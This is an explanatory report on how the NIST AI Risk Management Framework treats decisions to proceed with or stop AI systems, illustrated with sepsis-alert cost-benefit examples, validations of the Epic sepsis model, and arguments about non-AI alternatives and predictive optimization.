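# Deciding whether AI development or deployment should proceed, and when to stop, under the NIST AI Risk Management Framework

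## The NIST framework and where it speaks of stopping

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is an agency of the US Department of Commerce. Most of its work concerns measurement, such as calibrating instruments, keeping official time and selling reference materials that laboratories use to check their results. It also writes guidance on managing technical risks, including cybersecurity and privacy. NIST is not a regulator, so it cannot order a company to withdraw a product or fine anyone for ignoring its advice.

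In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress directed NIST to write guidance of this kind for artificial intelligence. NIST released the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), usually shortened to AI RMF, on January 26, 2023. The work took 18 months and involved more than 240 organizations from industry, universities, civil society and government, according to *AI Risk Management Framework*, a page at NIST's online AI Resource Center. The framework is meant for anyone who designs, develops, deploys or uses AI. It defines an AI system broadly, as a machine-based system that, for a given set of objectives, produces outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Because that definition covers both spam filters and the most capable chatbots, the framework cannot be very specific about when to stop.

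Use of the AI RMF is voluntary. OECD's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), an entry in the policy registry of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, also describes it as non-binding. An organization can adopt all of it, some of it or none. (US federal agencies do have duties to stop certain AI systems, but those come from White House policy and not from NIST.)

### The four functions

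The document has two parts. Part 1 explains how to think about AI risk and what makes a system trustworthy. Part 2, the Core, lists 72 numbered outcomes that an organization should reach. The outcomes fall into 19 categories under four headings, which NIST calls functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage.

Suppose a hospital is considering a system that predicts which patients will deteriorate overnight. Under Govern, the hospital's leadership decides who is accountable for the system and what policies apply to it. Govern also applies throughout the other three functions, Map, Measure and Manage. Under Map, staff write down what the system is for, which wards will use it, which laws apply and what happens to a patient it misses. Under Measure, they test the system and keep testing it once it is running. Under Manage, they use what they have learned to rank the risks, decide what to do about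 each one, and decide whether to go on at all.

Each outcome is numbered by function, category and position, so Manage 1.1 is the first outcome in the first category of the Manage function. The outcomes describe results, usually without specifying who must achieve them. Manage 1.1, for example, begins "A determination is made" but does not specify who makes it. A companion website, the Playbook, suggests actions for each outcome.

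NIST writes in *AI RMF Core* (2023), the web edition of Part 2, that the framework's actions "do not constitute a checklist" and are not necessarily a sequence of steps. Users may select some outcomes and leave others. Once a governance structure exists, they may take the functions in any order, though NIST expects most to begin with Map, and they should return to each function as circumstances change. The decision whether to proceed is therefore not made only once, and achieving every outcome does not by itself show that a system should be running.

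### Risk, tolerance, residual risk and TEVV

NIST takes most of its vocabulary from international standards. It defines risk as a composite of how likely an event is and how large its consequences would be. In the hospital, a missed deterioration might happen once in 5,000 patient-nights and result in a death, while a false alarm might happen every night and take up five minutes of a nurse's time. A composite measure lets staff rank these two risks. NIST gives no formula for combining likelihood and size of consequences. Multiplying them is the common method, but an organization could give extreme harms extra weight and still meet the definition. Consequences can also be good, which is why NIST often writes "negative risk" where most people would just say "risk".

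Risk tolerance is an organization's readiness to bear risk in order to reach its objectives. The hospital might accept one missed case in 5,000 patient-nights and refuse to run the system at one in 500. NIST does not supply the number. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), the web edition of the opening chapter, says that tolerance depends on the application and can shift with laws, policies and norms. It says organizations should follow the risk criteria of their sector or profession where these exist, and otherwise define a reasonable tolerance themselves. NIST also concedes that specifying tolerances for AI remains difficult, and that in some contexts a risk management framework may therefore not yet be readily applicable. This concession matters because a rule such as "stop when the risk exceeds your tolerance" cannot be applied until someone has chosen a tolerance, and is then only as strict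 as that choice.

Residual risk is what remains after an organization has taken measures against a risk. If the hospital adds an hourly nurse's round, the residual risk is that the system and the nurse both miss the same patient. This is the definition in Part 1, but Manage 1.4 defines negative residual risks as the sum of all unmitigated risks. If the hospital halves a risk, the remaining half counts as residual under Part 1 but, read literally, not under Manage 1.4, because the risk is no longer unmitigated. The Part 1 definition is more useful for deciding whether to proceed, since patients still bear the risk that remains.

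Test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) supplies the evidence for all these judgments. The hospital might run the system for three months without showing anyone its predictions, then compare them with what happened to the patients. TEVV changes over a system's life. During design it means checking the assumptions behind the system, and during development it means assessing the model. At deployment, the people responsible test the whole system in its working environment, and in operation they monitor it, track errors and watch for unplanned behavior. NIST adds that, ideally, the people who verify and validate are not the same people who test and evaluate. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private body that coordinates US standards, reports in *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) that in August 2026 NIST published the "TEVV-Athlon", a draft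 four-stage method for designing TEVV assessments.

NIST names several limits of the evidence. Laboratory results may differ from what happens in use, and some risks are latent early on and grow as a system adapts. A risk that nobody can measure properly is not necessarily high or low. Measure 1.1 calls for organizations to document the risks they cannot measure, but none of the framework's outcomes specifies whether to proceed when the most important risk is unmeasured.

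### Every provision on proceeding or stopping

Eight provisions bear directly on whether a system should go ahead, continue or end. The last column gives the lifecycle stage for each, inferred from the provision's wording where NIST does not specify one.

| Provision | Place in the AI RMF | In plain words | Stage at which it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial go/no-go decision | Part 2, introductory text to Map | After Map, the organization should know enough about the setting and likely impacts to decide whether to design, develop or deploy the system | Before design, development or deployment |
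| Cease clause | Part 1, section on risk prioritization | Where negative risk is unacceptable, stop development and deployment safely until the organization can manage the risk sufficiently | Any point in development or deployment |
| Manage 1.1 (the proceed determination) | Part 2, Manage table | Decide whether the system achieves its purpose and whether development or deployment should go on | Development and deployment, drawing on Map and Measure |
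| Manage 2.1 | Part 2, Manage table | Take into account what managing the risks will require, along with workable alternatives that do not use AI | Planning, and whenever the organization chooses how to reduce a risk |
| Manage 2.4 | Part 2, Manage table | Have working means, and people who know it is their job, to bypass, disconnect or switch off a system whose performance or outcomes do not fit its intended use | Operation, with preparation before deployment |
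| Govern 1.7 | Part 2, Govern table | Have a process for retiring systems safely, without adding risk or making the organization less trustworthy | End of life, with preparation earlier |
| Govern 2.3 | Part 2, Govern table | Executive leadership takes responsibility for decisions about the risks of developing and deploying AI | All stages |
| Measure 2.6 | Part 2, Measure table | Evaluate safety regularly; show that a system to be deployed is safe, that its residual negative risk is within tolerance and that it can fail safely | Before deployment, then regularly in operation |

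Several other passages support these by making clear that NIST regards going without a system as an ordinary result of risk management, though none adds a separate duty to decide whether to proceed. Manage 1.3 lists avoiding a risk as a possible response, along with mitigating, transferring and accepting it. The introduction to Measure lists removing a system from design, development, production or use as an option when desirable qualities conflict, as accuracy and privacy sometimes do. A passage on safety mentions the ability to shut down or modify systems that depart from their expected function.

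Six of the eight provisions are numbered outcomes, but the cease clause appears in the explanatory Part 1, in section 1.2.3 of the PDF (1.1.3 on the NIST website). It comes between a warning, in the previous paragraph, that trying to eliminate all negative risk can be counterproductive and a comment, in the next sentence, that low-risk systems may deserve lower priority. Someone looking for a rule about halting AI development would not naturally look there.

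Many users never read Part 1 closely. Compliance staff tend to work from the tables, where they copy the numbered outcomes into a spreadsheet and assign an internal control to each. Saxton's *NIST AI RMF 1.0* (2026), a privately made cross-reference between the framework and one such set of controls, has 72 items, the same as the number of outcomes in the four tables, which leaves no row for the cease clause in Part 1.

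Such a user would miss three gaps in these provisions. Manage 1.1 calls for a determination but sets no level of risk at which the organization must not proceed, so a careless decision to proceed satisfies its wording as well as a careful refusal does. Measure 2.6 comes closest to a threshold because it ties residual risk to risk tolerance, but it applies to a system the organization is about to deploy, which leaves out a model still in training that its developer has no present plan to release. Manage 2.4 covers systems whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with intended use, so on a literal reading it does not cover a system that causes serious harm while doing exactly what its owner intended.

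The cease clause fills both gaps. It applies to development as well as deployment, and it depends on the level of risk, whether or not the system is behaving as intended. It also specifies how to stop ("in a safe manner") and when work may resume.

Because the clause on stopping is in Part 1 and not in the tables, a reader who uses only the tables gets a process for deciding but no statement that some levels of risk should settle the decision. This loss is real but limited. The whole document is voluntary, so a numbered outcome is no more binding than a sentence in Part 1, and a competent team working through Manage 1.1 with honest test results would probably stop a dangerous system without having read the clause. The initial go/no-go decision is also described outside the tables, but this is less of a problem because anyone who reads the introduction to Map will find it, and Manage 1.1 covers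 a similar question later.

### The framework's status in December 2026

Version 1.0 is still the current text, but NIST is revising it, according to the agency's main page on the framework, *AI Risk Management Framework*. A notice above NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) on the AI Resource Center site says that the White House AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025 directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

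No revised text or public draft had appeared by early December 2026. The removals that the Action Plan ordered do not affect the eight provisions in the table, since none of them mentions any of the listed topics. Among the numbered outcomes, the category most likely to be affected is Govern 3, which concerns workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility. If NIST deletes whole items there, later items could be renumbered, but Govern 1.7 and 2.3 come earlier. The notice does not limit the revision to deletions, so NIST could also reword or move the cease clause. The version number will give a first hint of the revision's scope, because under the agency's scheme a minor revision would be 1.1 and a major one 2.0. Separately, NIST committed in 2023 to a formal review, with outside comment, no later than 2028.

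Readers looking for the new version should also know that US agencies have called AI "Super Intelligence", or SI, since the end of September 2026. According to "What's In A Name?" by the law firm Arnold & Porter (November 2026), an executive order of September 29 told agencies to use the term but did not change the legal definition of AI. In federal documents, SI therefore means AI of any kind and does not imply that a system surpasses human beings. It is easy to confuse with "superintelligence", which in the research literature still means a machine far more capable than people.

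The new name has spread quickly. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026), a draft dated November 9, discusses attacks on "SI systems" and continues a series that NIST used to number under "AI". The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises national banks, has given its examiners a framework for judging banks' use of SI in credit decisions, payments and fraud detection. The Cyber AI Profile from NIST's cybersecurity center, the NCCoE, is now the *Cyber SI Profile*. NIST's (2017) general topic page on AI is now titled *Super intelligence*, though its menu still lists the AI Risk Management Framework under the old name.

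## Judging whether a system meets its purpose and should proceed

Manage 1.1 contains two separate judgments: whether an AI system achieves its purpose, and whether its owner should proceed with it. NIST's *AI RMF 2nd Draft* (2022) used a single "whether" for both, describing a determination about whether a system achieves its purpose "and should proceed in development or deployment". The final 2023 text adds a second "whether" before the part about proceeding. Under the draft wording, a team could more easily treat a good test result as permission to launch.

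### A system can work and still be intolerable

Whether a system works is a separate question from whether its risks are within the organization's tolerance. A system can meet both conditions, only one, or neither.

When the risk is tolerable, the decision to proceed depends on whether the system achieves its purpose, as two hospital alerts show. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a review of nursing research, describes a study by Gallo and colleagues of an alert that prompts a nurse and a physician to confer about a patient who may be getting worse. The study compared patients just above the alert's threshold with patients just below it and found that the alert reduced escalations of care by 10.4 percentage points. The alert works, and its risk is tolerable because a false alarm leads only to a short conversation, so it should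 probably proceed. The same review describes a trial by Scott and colleagues of an alert for septic shock, the most dangerous stage of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The main measure of early treatment was 39.0% in one group and 38.9% in the other. An alert like that may be harmless, but it does not achieve its purpose, so the hospital has little reason to keep it.

A system can carry an intolerable risk whether or not it meets its purpose. An app that names any stranger from a photograph might be right 99% of the time, which is all its developer intended, and still be unacceptable because a violent man could use it to find a former partner who has moved away. A program that calculates chemotherapy doses and gets one in fifty wrong by a factor of ten fails at its purpose and also carries an intolerable risk.

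A system that does not work usually should not be deployed, because it has no benefits to outweigh even a small risk. During development, however, the failure may only mean that the engineers have more work to do.

### What evidence bears on each judgment

Evidence about purpose starts with the record that staff make under the Map function. NIST calls for them to document the system's intended purposes, users and settings (Map 1.1), its potential benefits (Map 3.1) and the potential costs of errors, including non-monetary ones (Map 3.2). The wording of the purpose can decide whether a system meets it. For example, a hospital alert that fires an hour after a doctor has ordered antibiotics could meet the purpose "identify patients with sepsis" but not "get patients with sepsis treated sooner".

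Measure 2.5 then calls for a demonstration that the system is valid and reliable. In NIST's *Measure*, the Playbook chapter on testing, the agency distinguishes three forms of validity:

- Construct validity means that a test measures the concept it claims to measure.
- Internal validity means that some other factor is not producing the result.
- External validity means that the result holds outside the conditions in which the developers trained the system.

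The chapter also suggests, under Measure 2.3, that organizations measure false positives and false negatives in the setting where people will use the system.

Measure 2.6, on safety, supplies the evidence about whether the system's risks are tolerable. NIST suggests testing the system under stress and in conditions like those of past incidents and near-misses, and continually comparing the results with the organization's risk tolerance. Some figures bear on both whether the system works and whether its risks are tolerable. For example, a high rate of missed cases is evidence that a sepsis alert does not work, and it is also a safety risk if nurses take the absence of an alert as reassurance.

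Under Measure 1.1, the Playbook suggests defining acceptable limits for performance. NIST does not specify when to do this, but it makes sense to set the limits before anyone sees the results. Otherwise, a team that has spent a year on a system will be tempted to accept whatever score it got.

### Weighing risks against benefits

*Manage*, the NIST Playbook chapter that covers Manage 1.1, describes formally weighing a system's negative risks against its benefits as standard practice. It suggests using TEVV results, considering tradeoffs in connection with real uses, and tracking both risks and benefits after deployment, but it gives no method for weighing them. The 2022 draft included an outcome on assessing benefits against impacts, Map 5.3, but the final text omits it. A user who works only from the tables will therefore find outcomes about documenting benefits and costs, but none that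 explicitly calls for weighing them.

Suppose a hospital is weighing whether to use a sepsis alert. It admits 10,000 patients a year, and 5% of them develop sepsis. The alert flags 60% of the patients with sepsis and wrongly flags 10% of the others, which gives 300 correct alerts and 950 false ones a year. Staff already suspect sepsis in two thirds of the correctly flagged patients, so the alert can change care for only 100 of them.

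The hospital also has to decide how much a false alert matters. Each one takes up a nurse's time and may result in unnecessary tests or antibiotics. Suppose the hospital judges that treating one patient earlier is worth putting up with 15 false alerts. The benefit is then 100 × 15 = 1,500, the cost is 950, and the alert comes out ahead by 550. In general:

Net benefit = N × [p × s × u × V − (1 − p) × f]

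N is the number of patients, p is the share who develop sepsis (the base rate), and s is the share of those patients whom the alert flags. Among correctly flagged patients, u is the share whom staff had not already suspected of having sepsis. V is the value of one earlier treatment, measured in false alerts, and f is the false-alarm rate among patients without sepsis. The table changes one input at a time.

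| Case | Patients treated earlier | False alerts | Net benefit | Value of V at which the hospital breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 | 950 | +550 | 9.5 |
| False-alarm rate is 17% instead of 10% | 100 | 1,615 | −115 | 16.2 |
| Base rate is 2% instead of 5% | 40 | 980 | −380 | 24.5 |
| Staff already suspect 80% of the correctly flagged patients | 60 | 950 | −50 | 15.8 |

Each change reverses the answer. The fall in the base rate has the largest effect, because it removes most of the patients the alert could help but leaves almost as many people who could trigger false alarms. In the last row, the alert is as accurate as in the first, but it adds less because the staff are better, which a hospital would miss if it tested only the software. In the 2022 draft, Map 3 called for comparing benefits and costs with "the status quo", which here means the staff working without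 the alert. The final text refers to "appropriate benchmarks", a broader term that could allow a comparison with a rival product instead.

All of these answers depend on V, which is a value judgment. A hospital that set V at 25 would proceed in all four cases. NIST does not supply a value for V, just as it does not supply a risk tolerance. For many systems, the quantities are harder to compare than they are here. For example, there is no obvious way to weigh an invasion of privacy against a faster diagnosis. In notes on NIST's second draft, Chris McClean of the consultancy Avanade warned that prioritizing risks would be difficult because several of the categories cannot be measured in the same way.

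A positive total is also not enough to justify proceeding, because it doesn't show that the patients who receive unnecessary antibiotics are different from those the alert saves. Measure 2.6 separately requires that the residual risk stay within the organization's tolerance, however large the benefits to other people.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems sells the electronic record software that many US hospitals use. In 2018 it released a model meant to give early warning of sepsis by estimating each patient's risk from data in the record. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

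In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published an external validation, meaning a test by people other than the developer on patients the developer had not used. They compared the model's scores with what happened to all adults admitted to the university's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019, a total of 38,455 hospitalizations. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or 7%. At the alert threshold they examined, the model flagged 33% of the sepsis cases and missed the other 1,709. It still generated alerts in 18% of all hospitalizations, and about 12% of those alerts were correct.

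The usual summary of such results is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who has the condition than to one who does not. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The Michigan figure was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The researchers called their result substantially worse than Epic's, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

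The model did even worse when compared with clinicians. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, while about 6,100 hospitalizations had false alerts. By the reasoning in the example above, treating one of these patients earlier would have had to justify about 33 false alerts. The number would be higher if some of the 183 alerts had not led to earlier treatment.

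Epic replied that a higher alert threshold would have reduced the false positives, as Healthcare IT News also reported. That is true, but the model would also have missed more cases, and it was already missing two thirds of them. Epic's other reply, about what counts as sepsis, is more serious. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the study's researchers conceded that Epic's own analysis was not wrong. But Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which the researcher considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. So the model may have predicted sepsis as Epic defined it, but a hospital would not buy it for that purpose.

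Later evaluations mostly confirmed the Michigan result:

- A study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals found that the model did worse where sepsis was more common and patients were sicker, according to Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.
- Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, tested it in two county emergency departments. It flagged 14.7% of sepsis cases, with a median warning time of zero minutes.
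- Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, pooled three studies and obtained an AUROC of 0.65, with a confidence interval (0.61 to 0.70) that did not overlap with Epic's.

In the most informative follow-up, Michigan researchers calculated the model's accuracy at different points in the hospital stays of about 77,000 adults (University of Michigan, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, 2024). Over the whole stay, the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time, and a hospital that relied on that figure would have concluded that the system worked. The figure was 62% when the researchers used only predictions from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% when they used only those from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. They suspected that the model was picking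 up on the tests and treatments that clinicians order once they already suspect sepsis.

These problems correspond closely to the Playbook's three forms of validity. Billing codes were a poor stand-in for sepsis (construct validity), clinicians' suspicions influenced the predictions (internal validity), and results from Epic's test sites did not carry over to other hospitals (external validity). A hospital that had properly applied Measure 2.5 before turning the model on would have had a good chance of finding at least one of them.

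Epic released a clearly better second version in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own patients' data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and was still 0.80 to 0.90 when counting only predictions from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis. At a threshold that flagged 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients went on to have sepsis.

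The differences between sites matter for the decision. At the University of Michigan, 4.1% of the encounters in the analysis involved sepsis and the false-alarm rate was 17%. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, the figures were 1.8% and 4%. Using these figures in the formula above, with the same invented values for V and for what staff already suspect, gives a net benefit per 10,000 patients of about −400 at Michigan and +150 at MetroHealth. MetroHealth has the higher net benefit despite its lower base rate because its false-alarm rate is much lower. The table changes one input at a time, but real hospitals differ in several at once, and a result from one hospital is weak evidence for another.

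Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, tested the second version before considering whether to use it. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the model on 198,494 encounters without showing clinicians the scores. The AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three established definitions of sepsis they used. Manage 1.1 implies this order, with evidence gathered before the decision. Because the results vary with the definition, the hospitals have to choose one before they can say whether the model achieves its purpose.

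Neither evaluation measured whether patients did better, which depends on what staff do with an alert as well as on its accuracy. In a randomized trial of 598 emergency patients with sepsis, a warning flag combined with an automatic notice to a pharmacist reduced the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*. Scott's septic-shock alert made no material difference to the time to antibiotics. An AUROC alone therefore cannot show that a system achieves the purpose of faster treatment.

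### Systems with no single purpose

People disagreed about the sepsis model's purpose, but nobody doubted that it had only one. A general-purpose model, such as the ones behind today's chatbots, can write code, summarize a medical record or draft a fraudulent email, and its developer may not have any of these uses particularly in mind.

In UC Berkeley's *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook* (2022), Anthony Barrett, Dan Hendrycks and three colleagues objected that singular words such as "purpose" and "use" imply that a system has only one. They argued that focusing on a single intended use for models such as OpenAI's language model GPT-3 could hide valuable opportunities and serious risks, and could keep organizations from identifying uses they ought to forbid. They recommended using plurals throughout and looking for "off-label" uses and deliberate misuse.

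The final text partly addresses this. Manage 1.1 now refers to "purposes", and Map 1.1 includes "potentially beneficial uses" alongside the intended ones. But Manage 2.4 still has "intended use", and the Playbook's version of Manage 1.1 still has "intended purpose".

The framework's plural wording does not explain how to reach one decision about a system with thousands of uses. One answer is for organizations to decide on each use separately. A hospital can approve a language model for drafting discharge letters and refuse it for choosing drug doses, with separate evidence for each. The UC Berkeley group similarly proposed that organizations list the plausible uses, consider assessing each, and add the misuse cases to their risk records.

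Deciding separately whether each use should proceed works well for an organization that deploys a model in a few known ways, but much less well for the developer, who releases one model to everybody. The release makes all of the model's uses possible at once, including those that nobody has listed. A policy that forbids a use does not prevent it, and if the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), other people can run it without any policy.

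Risks can also add up across uses that look acceptable separately. Suppose 1,000 organizations each use the same model for a different task, and each accepts a 0.1% chance per year of a serious failure. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one in a given year is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. If they all stem from one flaw in the model, failures occur in fewer years but many happen together, which could be worse when the users include hospitals and power companies. No single deployer can see these accumulated or correlated harms. The Berkeley group listed both among the risks to society that organizations should look for.

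Developers also have to decide whether to train a model before they know everything it will be able to do, so they may not yet have a list of uses to assess. For general-purpose models, Manage 1.1 therefore requires a judgment about the model as a whole as well as judgments about particular uses. The framework's wording permits this but contains little guidance on how to do it.

### Why the go/no-go decision is only "initial"

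NIST's second draft called the decision that follows Map "a go/no-go decision". The final text calls it "an initial go/no-go decision", which implies that later ones will follow. That fits the order of the work, because after Map an organization knows what a system is for and whom it might affect, but it may not have tested anything. A "go" at that stage is permission to find out more, and the organization reconsiders the question under Manage 1.1, when it has test results.

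The process continues after deployment, since the Playbook's advice on Manage 1.1 includes tracking risks and benefits while the system is running. NIST does not specify how often to repeat the determination or which events should trigger it. Reasonable triggers would include a new version, a different group of patients or users, and outside evidence that contradicts the developer's figures.

The Michigan validation of the first Epic model appeared in 2021, and an improved version of the model followed in 2022. Yet Wong and colleagues report that more than 100 health care organizations were still using the original as of August 2025.

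## Non-AI alternatives and the option not to build

An AI system can achieve its purpose at a tolerable risk and still be the wrong choice, because something other than AI might do the same job better or for less money. Under Manage 2.1, organizations should consider the resources needed to manage AI risks, "along with viable non-AI alternative systems, approaches, or methods", to reduce the size or likelihood of potential impacts.

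The outcome requires little, because an organization can take an alternative into account without testing it and can choose the AI system even if the alternative is better. The outcome also treats alternatives as a way to reduce impacts, so on a narrow reading it does not cover a harmless AI system that wastes money.

In the Playbook, NIST suggests giving risk management teams the resources to set up a process for considering non-automated, semi-automated and other procedural alternatives. It does not define these terms, but a hospital considering an AI alert for patients who get worse overnight could find an example of each. Without automation, nurses could check vital signs more often. A semi-automated method could use software to calculate a published score from those signs and leave the response to a nurse. A procedural alternative could be to move the frailest patients to beds near the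 nurses' station.

Manage 2.1 belongs to the last of the four functions, so a team that takes them in order will have tested a system, and probably grown attached to it, before considering the alternatives. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2022), in comments on NIST's second draft, noted that the draft Playbook called for considering non-AI solutions before design. The ACLU wanted organizations to keep reconsidering them throughout a system's life and to record which approaches they had compared, the merits and flaws of each, and how they chose. Manage 2.1 does not go into that much detail.

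### Not building, building something simpler, and changing nothing

If the hospital cancels the AI alert, it could spend the money on a second night nurse, build a simpler tool such as a one-page score sheet, or leave the night shift as it is.

These choices need different justifications. Evidence that the AI alert is unreliable is a reason not to build it, but does not show that the existing process is acceptable. If the night staff miss one deteriorating patient in three, they will continue to do so after the hospital cancels the project. A score sheet can also miss patients, so it needs testing as well. A nurse can at least see how the total was calculated.

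### The arguments for not building

In *When the Implication Is Not to Design (Technology)*, Baumer and Silberman (2011) proposed three questions for designers of computer systems. The answer to any of them can be a reason not to build.

They ask whether a low-tech or no-tech approach would be equally viable. One of their examples is a proposal to put temperature sensors in a garden to show where tomatoes would grow best, when the gardener could ask the neighbors. Equal viability can be harder to establish at a larger scale. Neighbors can advise one gardener for free, but an organization with 100,000 customers may have no equivalent source of advice.

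They also ask whether the technology would do more harm than the situation it is meant to improve. Churchgoers who considered a handheld device for taking notes during services worried that it would disturb their inner stillness. The researchers learned of this problem by showing people a design concept, which is much cheaper to make than a finished product. This partly answers the objection that designers often cannot know the harm until they have built something and tried it.

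Baumer and Silberman's last question is whether the technology solves the actual problem or only a version of it that suits a computer. A carbon calculator can show that a hybrid car emits less than a gasoline car, but it leaves out battery disposal and does not prompt the user to consider a bicycle. The warning is fair, but rules and human judgment simplify too, and a partial answer can be useful to someone who knows what it omits. Baumer and Silberman still tell designers to keep building technology.

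The Playbook's references for Manage 1 include *When Not to Design, Build, or Deploy* (Barocas, Biega and colleagues, 2020). It is a one-page abstract for a conference session and consists mainly of questions. Its most useful premise is that an engineer or student who thinks a project is unacceptable typically has no say in whether it goes ahead. If so, organizations need a way for such objections to reach the people who decide. But engineers have no special right to decide for the public either, and a company that refuses a project may leave it to a less careful competitor.

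Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, make a much more developed argument about one class of systems. They define "predictive optimization" as using machine learning predictions about people's futures to make decisions about them. Examples include tools that help decide who gets bail, a loan or a job interview.

Their argument starts from developers' claims that these tools are accurate, fair and efficient. They say that a tool that does not live up to these claims fails a minimum condition for legitimacy. One could object that a tool may fall short of its marketing and still be better than whatever it replaces.

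The next premise is that seven flaws arise from the modeling process itself, so technical fixes cannot remove them without also removing what made the approach attractive. The strongest objection is that the alternatives have many of the same flaws.

| Flaw | Example or explanation | Do rules and human judgment have it too? |
|---|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | A student likely to drop out may be moving to another city, so help would achieve little | Yes, though a person can ask why the student is leaving |
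| The data measure the wrong thing | Re-arrest stands in for re-offending | Yes for rules; people can consider things that are not in the records |
| The data come from a different population | A bail tool's users include places with less than a tenth of the violent re-offending in its training data | Yes, though staff may notice the difference |
| Social outcomes are hard to predict | Some crimes happen on the spur of the moment | Yes |
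| Error rates differ between groups | If groups have different base rates, a calibrated score cannot give them equal false-positive rates | Yes, and the differences are harder to measure in human decisions |
| People cannot easily contest the result | Nobody can explain the score to the person it affects | Less so for short, published rules; human decisions vary |
| People adapt to the system | Applicants fill their résumés with keywords | Yes, and published rules may be easier to exploit |

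Most of these are reasons to be wary of basing decisions on predictions at all, whoever or whatever makes them. The clearest advantage of a short rule list is that people can understand and challenge it.

Wang and colleagues then tested their premise on eight widely used systems and found some evidence of every flaw in every system. But they rated the evidence as partial or circumstantial in 34 of the 56 combinations of system and flaw. They plausibly attribute this mainly to developers' secrecy and a lack of research, but missing information doesn't prove that a flaw exists. They chose the eight systems partly for their importance, so less important systems could be better or worse.

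Wang, Kapoor and colleagues conclude that developers should have to justify a predictive optimization system before deploying it, and that critics should not have to prove harm each time. They called these systems "presumptively illegitimate" in the 2023 draft, while the abstract of the journal version (2024) says the concerns they raise cause predictive optimization to "fail on its own terms".

This conclusion is flawed because it puts the whole burden of proof on the new system. Human decisions can be inconsistent, biased and expensive, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, and many bureaucratic rules are untested. Not building can therefore do serious harm. *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024) reports an estimate by Kleinberg and colleagues that replacing judges' bail decisions with a machine learning model could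 cut the number of people in pretrial detention by 40%, with no increase in crime and smaller racial disparities. Even if the true figure were half that, keeping the existing process would mean jailing many people unnecessarily.

But courts have options besides a bail model and the present system. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Fishbane and colleagues in which reminding defendants of their court dates reduced missed appearances. Wang and colleagues also concede that a flawed predictive system may be legitimate if every alternative, including shutting it down, either leaves its flaws in place or causes other serious harm. They therefore come close to demanding a proper comparison of the alternatives, which is more than Manage 2.1 requires.

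### How well simple methods do

The Fragile Families Challenge tested how much complex methods improve predictions of life outcomes. It used data from a study that followed thousands of US families with children born around 2000. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020) describes how 160 teams predicted six outcomes when the child was 15, including school grades, eviction and a caregiver's layoff. The teams had 12,942 pieces of information about each family, collected between the child's birth and age 9, and trained their models on the actual outcomes for 2,121 families. The organizers scored the predictions on families whose outcomes the teams had not seen.

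The measure was R², where 0 means no better than predicting the average for everyone and 1 means perfect prediction. The best scores were about 0.2 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades, and close to zero for the other four outcomes. The winning models did only slightly better than a simple benchmark.

A study of COMPAS, a risk assessment tool that US courts use, had a similar result. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid of Dartmouth College recruited 400 people online, showed each one 50 short descriptions of real defendants, and asked them to predict whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. On average they were right 62% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS. Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) also reports that a model with only two variables, age and number of prior convictions, matched the accuracy of COMPAS,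 which uses more than 100.

Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) suspected in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* that the experiment had made the task unusually easy for people. Participants saw only five highly relevant facts about each defendant and learned after every guess whether they had been right. About half of the defendants reoffended, so participants could not be misled by a low base rate. Lin's team repeated the experiment under similar conditions and got almost the same result, but people did worse than the algorithms on three other datasets.

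The gap between algorithms and participants was widest when participants got no feedback, as is usual for judges. In predicting rearrest for violent crime, which happened to 11% of defendants, COMPAS was right 89% of the time, participants with feedback 83%, and participants without it 60%. In another dataset in which few people returned to prison, participants without feedback read fuller descriptions and rated each person's risk. The half they rated riskiest contained 58% of the people who returned to prison, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. The figure was 74% for an existing checklist-based tool and 80% for the researchers' own statistical model.

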